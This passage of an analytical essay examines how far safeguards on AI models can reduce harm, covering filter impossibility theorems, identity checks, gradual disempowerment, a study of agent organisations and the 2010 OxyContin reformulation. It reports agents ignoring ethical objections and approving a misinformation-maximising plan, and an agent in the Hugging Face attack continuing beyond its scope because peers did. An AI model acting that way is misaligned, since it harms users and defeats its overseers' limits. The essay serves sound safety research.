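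A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it applies only where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They note that where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. A nerve agent recipe in plain English is closer to the easy case, so an output filter might catch it even if the prompt filter missed the request.

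They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that government auditors should therefore have access to models' internals. The theorems support this if "safe" means safe against every possible attack on every possible model. The theorems don't show how often a filter fails against the attacks people actually attempt, and the classifiers Anthropic tested stopped nearly all of those. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a similar point about related theorems on verifying that a model is aligned. He doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but accepts that such worst-case results do not make every restricted case hard.

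The theorems also don't cover some filters that developers already use. Linear probes work from inside the model, so they aren't external in the sense the proof requires. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a roundup of research from January 2026, calls such probes a practical and deployed part of the safeguards on leading models. If a model decoded a hidden request, the decoded text would have to exist somewhere inside it, where a probe might detect it, though nobody has proved that one would.

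The result still deserves attention even though the model in the proof is artificial. Ball and colleagues point to the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which a thief took more than $60 million through a type of flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. In practice, a developer that uses vastly more computing power for its model than for its filters probably leaves room for attackers to hide requests that the filters lack the computing power to detect.

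### When two users cannot be told apart

Even a filter with unlimited computing power could not determine who was asking. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they then told it that they suspected a coworker of planning this against them and wanted to be prepared, it listed likely tactics, with examples, that a bully could use as well as a victim could.

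To find out when a cleverer answer could help only the victim, Mattsson and colleagues model the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI with more information than either player gives advice, which both players hear because the AI can't tell them apart.

In one of their games, a treasure worth 1 is in one of two places, with equal probability, and an attacker and a defender each pick a place to search. A player who alone picks the right place gets the whole treasure. Otherwise each gets half. Without advice, both players guess, and each can expect 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender always picks correctly. The attacker guesses wrong half the time, which gives the defender 1, and right half the time, which gives the defender 1/2, so the defender averages 3/4, or 1/4 more than without advice.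 If the AI tells both players, both pick the right place and each gets 1/2, so the defender gains nothing from the advice.

The main theorem concerns games in which the players have all the facts but may not be able to work out their best plans. In almost all such games, someone who knows the defender's best plan can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which computer scientists believe is easier than solving the game from scratch. If the AI's public advice always tells the defender enough to find her best plan, an attacker who calculates at least as well can find that plan too, and then work out his own. Mattsson and colleagues conclude that, unless the AI can tell who is asking, advice that is fully useful to the defender in every game also gives the attacker what he needs in every game.

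The words "fully useful" matter because partial advice can favour one side. Another of their games has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation lets the defender win outright in two of them and the attacker in the other two. If the AI announces the situation every time, each side wins half the time, which is no better for the defender than silence. If it speaks only in the two situations that favour the defender, she wins both of those and can expect to win half of the rest, for an average of 3/4. Similarly, when the researchers asked Claude for an answer that would help only a sincere victim, it suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague, which seems much more useful to a victim than to a bully.

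Working out which facts to hold back is often hard, and for some games it is intractable even for a computer. The theorem also assumes an attacker who is as capable as the defender and wants only to hurt her. Mattsson and colleagues chose this kind of conflict because it allows exact definitions of help and harm, and they don't claim that most real situations are like it. The theorem doesn't cover a novice who can't turn a description of a defence into an attack.

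### What an identity check adds

Neither line of argument undermines access control, because it gives the developer information about the user that isn't in the text. The idea predates the current debate. *Structured access* (2022) pointed out that a developer who didn't want people to use its model for medical diagnosis could vet users instead of removing medical text from the training data.

Wybitul applies the idea to biology, proposing a system that would refuse sensitive questions unless the user has the right credentials. An identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, might be enough for moderately risky topics, while the question about surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. If a developer required credentials only for questions its model now refuses, honest users would lose nothing and some would gain an answer. Requiring them for questions the model now answers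 would inconvenience people, but perhaps not many. Wybitul estimates that a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries.

This proposal also avoids part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to giving models more personal information, because a separate program can check the credential and pass the model only the topics it may discuss. But the company would still hold records linking real names to sensitive questions, and Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks. Researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates could also lose access.

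Developers learn little about a user's purpose from identity alone. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also examine how the user intends to use the model and later watch for sudden changes in the account's activity. Attackers can respond by inventing a purpose or behaving well until they get what they want. According to Mattsson and colleagues, whether such checks help depends on what the developer can verify and how hard it is for an attacker to imitate an honest user.

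Passing as a legitimate user is hard when an attacker would need a biosafety certificate. It is easy in the case of the discount email, because anyone may run a shop and no certificate separates honest shopkeepers from thieves. Checking names might deter some thieves and help the police afterwards, but email scanners would still have to catch most of the malicious emails.

Sometimes nobody knows the missing fact when a request is made. Großmann imagines a drug company that uses AI to improve how a protein binds to its target. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same assistance could now help someone make a weapon. An identity check at the time would rightly have approved the company.

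## The case that incentives cause the harm, however well models behave

Email scanners, like safeguards on models, are meant to stop an attacker, but some harms have no attacker. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that looking only at the last step before a harm narrows governments' choice of policies to issuing ethical guidelines for engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing culprits. These policies work when a different choice by one person would have prevented the harm.

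They argue that in many situations it would have made little difference. They compare such cases to avalanches, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. Historians dispute whether the railway timetables of 1914 helped cause the war, but if they did, a more patient minister in one capital would still have faced the same timetables and danger of mobilising too late.

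AI could similarly raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, a state that feared losing them might escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. If it happened, a safeguard would have no misbehavior to detect, because the software that tracked the submarines would be doing what its owner wanted.

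Rules that change everyone's behaviour together could still help. Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can make such rules, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and expertise. No authority stands above competing countries, but they have sometimes agreed on such rules, as in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

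### How institutions could stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think a larger reason is that these institutions need people in order to function. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because employers need their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP paid to workers stayed near 60% for over a century.

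If AI became better and cheaper than people at nearly all mental work, displaced workers might have few other tasks to move to. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. A company that kept people checking every decision would be slower than a rival that didn't, so even managers who preferred human oversight would feel pressure to drop it. Wages would no longer be people's main source of income, and workers would lose the leverage they get from being able to strike.

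Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them reasons to educate citizens and to avoid angering them too much. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to become less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive. It might replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order, with AI systems that would not refuse. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws, and even to find out what the existing laws were.

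Culture has had a similar protection. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can create ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues describe an early and mostly harmless example, Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company.

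Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions cannot be relied on to correct failing ones. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The payments would solve the economic problem only as long as the government chose to continue them.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities, and humanity might even die out. Either could happen while every AI system did its own task correctly. Kulveit and colleagues therefore look for remedies outside the model, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. They expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because each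 limit gives up some of AI's value and so creates a reason to evade the limit. A country that adopted such limits on its own might also fall behind the others.

This argument depends on a series of conditions, and the most important one, that AI replaces people in nearly all work, has not been met. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. However, some of the effects might occur without full replacement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real chatbot use, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams outcompete people because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still do part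 of it.

### Obedient AI and concentrated power

A dictator today needs thousands of officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order, leak a document or change sides. Some philosophers argue that AI which reliably does what its operator wants would be dangerous because it would give the operator a workforce that never refuses. The law could restrict how a president uses such systems, but systems built to obey the president wouldn't enforce the law against him, and the people who tried to might have no comparable systems of their own.

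On this view, the risk that AI acts against its operator's wishes would mostly end once developers learned how to prevent it. Obedient AI would still be a risk for as long as it existed, because a well-meaning operator can change or hand control to someone worse.

A developer could train a model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, so in one sense a safeguard could reduce this harm. But the developer, and any government with authority over it, would have to want a model that could refuse them. Such a model would also have to resist some of its own operators' instructions, which is close to the behaviour that much alignment work tries to prevent.

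### Groups of well-behaved agents

Another version of the argument does not depend on an ambitious leader or a distant future. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that systems that are each aligned may not behave well together. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere.

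The researchers gave the same tasks to single AI agents and to organisations of agents built from the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks were consulting jobs, based on cases in which US federal agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. In one, a regional bank wanted to grow its profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a proposal. The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories drew more views on average. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

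A language model graded the consulting proposals on business value and ethics, using principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of that gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals counted as perfectly ethical, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers excluded refusals. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their origin also found a gap, giving the organisations an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

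The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, when a manager split up the work, an agent that only had to project revenue tended not to consider who might get hurt, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem. Second, when some agents raised ethical concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers didn't reliably help. In one run of the news task, an agent that had built a more balanced algorithm itself still approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

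Results with other models make the finding less general. The table shows how much lower the organisations scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude.

| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings and stayed the same in the third. OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. All of these models were old by late 2026.

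Großmann accepts a more basic limit, that none of the studies he cites, including this one, shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The group may only have exposed flaws that each agent already had. He also quotes an agent in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. After noting that the attack was outside the intended scope, it wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". An agent that carries on because its peers are doing so was not well aligned to begin with, though the peers seem to have made things worse.

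The evidence supports the conclusion that testing agents one at a time is not enough, but it doesn't show a limit in principle. When one company's agents work in one organisation, the developer can test the whole organisation and train the model on what goes wrong, and the results for Opus 4.5 suggest that better models sometimes help a great deal. Doing this is much harder when agents from many companies meet in a market, because no single developer controls the group. Großmann adds that the problem recurs at each level, since even a well-behaved group of agents has to deal with people and institutions that change in response to it.

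### Harm from many permissible acts

Public institutions often rely on the effort of using them to limit demand. Anyone may comment on a proposed regulation, and officials can read every comment partly because most people won't spend an evening writing one. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could flood government agencies with "paralyzing volumes of input". They stress that such risks come from widespread use rather than any one output, and that present AI systems are already capable enough to create them.

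Suppose a town plans a new road, and ten officials divide up the residents' comments and spend 15 minutes on each. Two hundred comments take them less than a working day. If AI makes writing so easy that 20,000 residents each send one, the officials need more than 62 working days. Nobody has done anything wrong, since each resident has used a legal right, perhaps with a better letter than they could have written alone.

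A developer could stop one account from sending thousands of comments under invented names, but it couldn't limit comments from 20,000 sincere residents unless its model refused to write to the council for anyone, which would mostly hurt people who find writing hard. The flood therefore shows a limit in principle on what developers can do more clearly than the experiments on groups of agents. The town has better options, such as asking for comments in a fixed form or grouping those that make the same point. It could also have an AI system summarise them, but officials would then be relying on AI to learn what residents want, which is the kind of dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Großmann suggests that developers and institutions work together directly when AI agents begin to overwhelm a public system.

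An acceptable act can also cause harm by changing the information used for the next decision. Großmann cites research on software that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. Officers record more crime where they patrol, so the software sends more of them there, and the difference in recorded crime between areas grows even if every record is accurate. A technical fix seems possible here, because a designer who knows about the loop can correct for the number of patrols.

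Permissible help can also add up for a single user. Großmann imagines a small hacking group that can break into familiar systems but would give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software. A model explains how the software works, interprets some logs and adapts existing code, and the attack becomes feasible. Unlike the town example, this case has an attacker with an account, and a developer that reviews the account's whole history has some chance of noticing the attack.

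### Would honest advisers be enough?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online commentary that describes itself as very rough, argues in its main reply that people could ask truly aligned AI where their decisions were leading. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would learn from truthful AI advisers that they were about to lose control, which none of them would want. The commentary argues that they could negotiate an agreement because there would be few of them, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help.

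The commentary also raises doubts about the economic steps in the argument. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. On this view, the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans holding power. The commentary's guess is that all humans losing power despite technical alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

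Defenders of the structural argument answer that good advice often changes little. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and still have not done enough. Those who follow good advice may also lose to competitors who don't. For example, one of two rival organisations might tell its AI to make it as powerful as possible, while the other adds the condition that people must stay in charge. If the condition slows the second organisation down and only the stronger one survives, the survivor will be the one without it. This assumes that the two can't reach an agreement and that the loser disappears, and the other side would dispute both assumptions.

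*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI system which can only talk gradually comes to act through its user, as the user stops questioning what it says. Checking at launch that no single answer can do much harm would miss this, because the user's trust grows afterwards. Some people may not want honest advice, and the commentary itself describes a possible future in which customers prefer flattering systems and companies supply them.

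The reply about advisers is convincing against the claim that everyone will lose power, since people at the top have every reason to ask for advice and the means to act on it. It is much weaker for an ordinary worker. A truthful adviser can't restore the leverage her labour once gave her, even if it tells her that she has lost it, and the government she wants to influence may be running thousands of better advisers. Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates among their remedies, so the disagreement is largely about how much such delegates could achieve.

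### When "structural" explains too much

If a harm has no culprit and no faulty machine, people may call it structural without having explained it. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into those with causes in society, those with causes in AI systems and those driven by harmful feedback loops. These categories are so broad that it is hard to think of an AI risk outside all three. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the word "safety" has similarly expanded to include milder harms and new kinds of harm.

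The opposite label, "misalignment", has the same weakness. Großmann warns that if people infer misalignment from any bad outcome, the word becomes an untestable catch-all for failure. He would set the target in advance and then check whether the system met it.

A structural explanation can be just as specific if it includes the incentive and a prediction of what would happen if that incentive changed. For the town, the explanation is that comments now take almost no effort to write. If that is right, charging a small fee or requiring people to attend a meeting should reduce the number of comments, though it would also keep out some residents with something to say. A claim that AI will destabilise trust, one of the effects Kilian discusses, needs the same kind of detail before anyone can check it.

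## Tests for whether a safeguard can reduce a harm

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument mainly on phishing, Kulveit and colleagues on wages and votes, and the designers of classifiers on chemical weapons. Each argument fits the harms it is based on, so adopting one of them does little to help someone judge a new harm. O'Keefe recommends judging case by case. Five questions, taken from these writers and from AI companies' policies, make that judgement more systematic.

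### Would the harm remain if every model behaved exactly as intended?

This question comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who pointed out that technologies can have far-reaching bad effects even when they "behave just as intended". We can answer it by imagining that every developer's safeguards block everything the developer wants to block, then looking at what harm is left. The displaced writer would still suffer the same loss, but the novice would get no help with the pathogen.

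A safeguard can reduce one part of a harm but not another. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them how they were written. A developer could block such a flood from one account, but not a flood of sincere letters like the one about the town's new road. Both can harm the same consultation, so it is better to test each route to the harm separately.

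The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Since that definition doesn't require a fault in any one system, many such risks would probably remain even if every model behaved well. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that when AI agents replace people, they often act faster, and more alike because they had similar training. If thousands of investors' agents responded to a fall in prices by selling, they could turn it into a crash, even though each did what its owner wanted. The paper describes structural risks from agents as mostly theoretical so far. Developers might also be able to make agents less alike. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) suggests that open models may behave more diversely because users can customise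 them more easily.

Tests on a model alone seldom show whether a safeguard can reduce a harm. According to Shah and colleagues, examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for specific inputs, but misuse, mistakes and structural risks also depend on where people use it. They give the example of a normally funny joke about death told to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't said so.

### Can a model refuse the harmful acts and still serve everyone else?

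The question about intended behaviour is too easy to satisfy on its own, because a model that refused to write any email would never help with phishing. This question therefore also requires that legitimate use continue, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing.

Anderljung and Hazell quantify this condition, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio measures how much more strongly a safeguard affects misuse than legitimate use. For a filter that blocks everything it flags, this is the chance that it flags a misuse divided by the chance that it flags a legitimate use. If the product is above 1, the harm the filter prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

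Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one phishing email for every 1,000 honest promotional emails, and that each phishing email does 100 times as much harm as an honest one does good. The value ratio is then 0.1. A filter that can't tell the two kinds apart flags them at the same rate, so its targetedness ratio is 1. The product is 0.1, which means the filter would block ten times as much benefit as harm. If the filter were twenty times as likely to flag a phishing email as an honest one, the product would be 2 and the filter would be worth having, but a model given only the text can't do this.

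The product of the two ratios can also be high for a safeguard that isn't targeted at all. Anderljung and Hazell think that DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from photographs of people, did more harm than good, so a restriction that made it useless would be welcome. Its value ratio was above 1, and even a filter that blocked every request would pass their test. Doing more harm than good is a good reason to withdraw an application, but only the targetedness ratio helps show whether a safeguard can reduce the harm while legitimate use continues.

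### Can a blocked user get the same help elsewhere?

Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea of marginal risk for open models, which is the risk these models add compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had mostly not made this comparison clearly. If an attacker can find the same instructions through a web search, the model adds little danger, so a refusal achieves little.

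The choice of comparison can reverse the answer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest tracking for dangers that meet several criteria, including being "net new". This means that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no access to frontier AI. A company that compared its model with its rivals' current models could reach the opposite conclusion. If five companies offered equally capable models, none with any safeguard against some misuse, each could truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, although the five together had created the danger. Compared with the tools of 2021, each model would add a lot.

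Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly guards against this reasoning. The company promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. This promise doesn't oblige the company to remove the risk.

Some people can also find help elsewhere more easily than others. In 2021, two researchers changed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules, so that it sought them out. Within hours, a laptop from 2015 produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a skilled chemist who lost access to one such program could perhaps build another. Anderljung and Hazell accept that some attackers could train their own models, but would still restrict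 access to reduce the number of people able to do harm.

### Does the safeguard work if only one developer adopts it?

Another test is whether a safeguard can reduce a harm when only one developer adopts it. Some safeguards work well alone. Better isolation of OpenAI's test systems, for example, could have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face whatever other companies did, because the danger came from OpenAI's own agents. But a developer that delays a dangerous capability to finish its safety tests may achieve little if a rival releases the same capability in the meantime.

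Anthropic describes the second situation as a collective action problem, in which each actor does better by not restraining itself, though all would be better off if everyone showed restraint. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot commit to doing alone. OpenAI similarly says that its own safeguards could reduce risk less if another company released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

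This argument benefits both companies by giving them a reason to avoid expensive promises. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen. The argument is still sound for harms that any one of several models could enable, but a company that relies on it should have to show that its rivals offer the same capability with weaker protection.

When a safeguard fails only because others haven't adopted it, an agreement could make it work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say such an agreement needs a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor them, and political means to punish those who cross them. Open-weight models make this harder, because even under a universal agreement people could keep using the copies they have already downloaded.

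### Does whoever controls the safeguard want to prevent the harm?

Even a safeguard that works perfectly won't prevent a harm that the person in charge of it wants. *TASRA* (2023) classifies harms that AI could do to whole societies, partly by responsibility and motive. Its decision tree starts with whether one group, such as a company or a military, is mainly accountable for the technology. Later branches depend on whether the creators intend harm and whether they act for a state. One resulting category is wilful indifference, in which the creators accept harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence.

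Narayanan and Kapoor describe a much milder conflict of interest, which affects testing. A developer has a reason to look for dangerous answers from its model, because it can correct them and avoid bad publicity. But if it builds the most powerful hacking system it can around the model and the system works, it may have no way to prevent other people from doing the same. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that could be used for attacks, so it would be better off not finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outside groups to lead this kind of testing, though they warn that outsiders can have biases too.

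Developers don't always control the safeguards on their models. With an open-weight model, the user controls them, and an attacker will remove them. When another company builds a product on the model, it shares control with the developer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of an outside company whose coding assistant is much more capable than the model it runs on. That company is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility for managing the risk.

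Safeguards also need to cover a developer's own staff, who may have tools with fewer restrictions than the public version. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, developers should make it hard for any insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on use. Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't.

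The law can sometimes align the controller's interests with everyone else's. Anderljung and Hazell cite a US law under which a cardholder pays at most $50 of a thief's charges. Someone else has to pay the rest, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. A similar rule for AI would make a developer pay for some of the harm its model enabled, but it would work only where a court could trace the harm to the model and had power over the developer.

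### Three kinds of limit

The table shows which answer to each question indicates a limit, and where to look for a remedy.

| Question | Answer that indicates a limit | Kind of limit | Where to look for a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the harm remain if every model behaved exactly as intended? | Yes | Limit in principle | Measures outside the model |
| Can a model refuse the harmful acts without refusing legitimate use? | No | Limit in principle | Measures outside the model |
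| Can a blocked user get the same help elsewhere? | Yes | Coordination failure | Rules that cover all developers |
| Does the safeguard work if only one developer adopts it? | No | Coordination failure | Rules that cover all developers |
| Does whoever controls the safeguard want to prevent the harm? | No | Conflict of interest | Someone with power over the controller |

People who confuse these limits tend to choose the wrong remedy. Better classifiers do little about a coordination failure. Neither better classifiers nor a shared rule would stop a government that writes the rules and wants to use AI against its own citizens.

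When a blocked user finds a substitute, AI developers have failed to coordinate only if the substitute is another model. No agreement among developers will stop a user from turning to a textbook. But in that case AI wasn't responsible for much of the harm, and the remedy is whatever people would have used before AI existed.

More than one limit can prevent safeguards from reducing a harm. For example, a developer might be unable to stop a certain kind of surveillance alone because rivals would sell the same service, and might also not want to stop it because the service is profitable. A rule that applied to all developers would address the first limit, but someone would have to impose it on developers who didn't want it.

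### A rough formula

The answers to most of these questions are matters of degree. A simple formula can show how partial answers combine. It is an aid to thought and not an established result:

share of harm prevented = a × c × d × (1 − s)

Harm here means only the harm that AI adds, so it excludes anything people would have done with a textbook. Of this harm, *a* is the share that comes from acts a model could refuse without refusing legitimate use. Of those acts, *c* is the share that people attempt on models with safeguards, and *d* is the share of these attempts that the safeguards block. The share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere is *s*.

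The answers to the first two questions determine a, and the answer to the question about substitution determines s. The number of developers who adopt the safeguard affects both c and s. No variable represents motive, but a controller who doesn't want to prevent the harm will leave d close to zero.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | a | c | d | s | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
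| Refusable acts, few substitutes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 77% |
| Refusable acts, many substitutes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 17% |
| Mostly legitimate acts, few substitutes | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 4% |

In all three cases, the safeguard blocks 95% of the attempts that reach it. When substitutes are common, a perfect filter would raise the harm prevented only from 17% to 18%. Halving the share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere, from 0.8 to 0.4, would raise it from 17% to 51%. In the last case, even perfect safeguards on every model could prevent at most 5% of the harm, because the upper limit is a.

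A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a more detailed method. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one that starts with how long a novice would need to cause a particular harm and how long novices are willing to keep trying. Testers then try to get around the safeguards, and the developer uses their results to estimate how much time the safeguards add. If the safeguards would have banned a tester's account, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one.

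Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice needs 12 months to make some weapon without the AI assistant, and that 5 would-be attackers would persist that long. With an unguarded assistant, the work takes 3 months, and 40 would persist. Getting around safeguards adds 6 months, for a total of 9, and 10 would persist. If everyone who persists succeeds, the assistant adds 35 successful attackers without safeguards and 5 with them.

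In this calculation, the safeguards prevent harm because most people give up, even though nobody is ever fully blocked. This is probably more realistic than assuming that safeguards block a fixed share of attempts, but it requires estimates of how patient attackers are, which Clymer and colleagues would get partly by surveying experts. It also covers only one route to one harm by one kind of attacker, a novice with less than $30,000. The rough formula is better suited to comparing very different harms, for which nobody has such estimates.

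### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats its factors as independent, but they can affect one another. If a developer makes its filter stricter, honest users tired of refusals may move to a rival without safeguards, and its popularity will make it easier for attackers to find. Suppose that, in the first case in the table, the share of attempts blocked rises from 0.95 to 0.99, but the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The harm prevented then falls from 77% to 62%.

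Averages also hide differences between attackers. The people most able to find a substitute are likely to be the most skilled and determined, and they may do most of the damage. If so, a safeguard that stops 77% of attempts could prevent much less than 77% of the harm.

Most harms have several causes, so the shares that run through each cause can add up to more than 100%. If an attacker needs both a model's advice and an order of synthetic DNA, all of the harm runs through each of them. A value of 1 for *a* therefore shows that safeguards on models could prevent the harm, but screening DNA orders might prevent it more cheaply.

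The value of *a* also depends on a judgement about which uses are legitimate. Anderljung and Hazell call misuse a contentious and political concept, and consider only cases that large parts of society would see as harmful. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable. A developer that declares more uses illegitimate raises *a* without improving any safeguard. For sexual images made without consent, *a* is low if people have a legitimate claim to generate nude images of consenting adults, and close to 1 if they don't.

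Whether a safeguard can reduce a harm depends partly on how developers design and release the product. Anyone who has a copy of a molecule-design program like MegaSyn can alter it to look for toxins. If the developer instead ran the program on its own servers, it could block results above a certain toxicity, approve exceptions for scientists working on antidotes, and record who requested what. Evaluators should therefore consider other versions of a product before concluding that no safeguard could reduce the harm.

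Finally, any estimate goes out of date. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that restricting what AI systems can do becomes less feasible as smaller and smaller groups become able to train advanced ones. In the formula, c would fall and s would rise, even if the best safeguards kept improving. The paper also recommends discouraging dangerous uses of a capability that has already spread, blocking the initial harm, and limiting the damage afterwards. Against phishing, these measures could be criminal penalties, email scanners and refunds from banks. The formula omits them, and they are most valuable for the harms where it gives a low number.

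## Four cases from before AI

Companies and governments put safeguards into dangerous products for decades before AI, and in some cases researchers have measured the effects. The same five questions apply to painkillers, cigarettes, nuclear weapons and refrigerators as to language models.

### A pill that resists crushing

OxyContin, a painkiller that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, contains a large dose of the opioid oxycodone, which the pill releases over 12 hours. People who crushed the pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original pill and sold only a new version that turned gummy instead of powdery when crushed. Patients who swallowed it whole got the same pain relief as before.

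Few safeguards separate harmful from legitimate use so well, since hardly any patient needs to crush a pill. The new version of OxyContin made the most dangerous kinds of misuse harder, though it couldn't stop anyone from swallowing too many pills. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that the share of Americans who said they misused OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

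Over the same four years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The timing alone doesn't prove a connection, because states were also closing down clinics that sold opioid prescriptions and setting up databases to track prescribing. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. Before 2010, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse of the old one had been most common.

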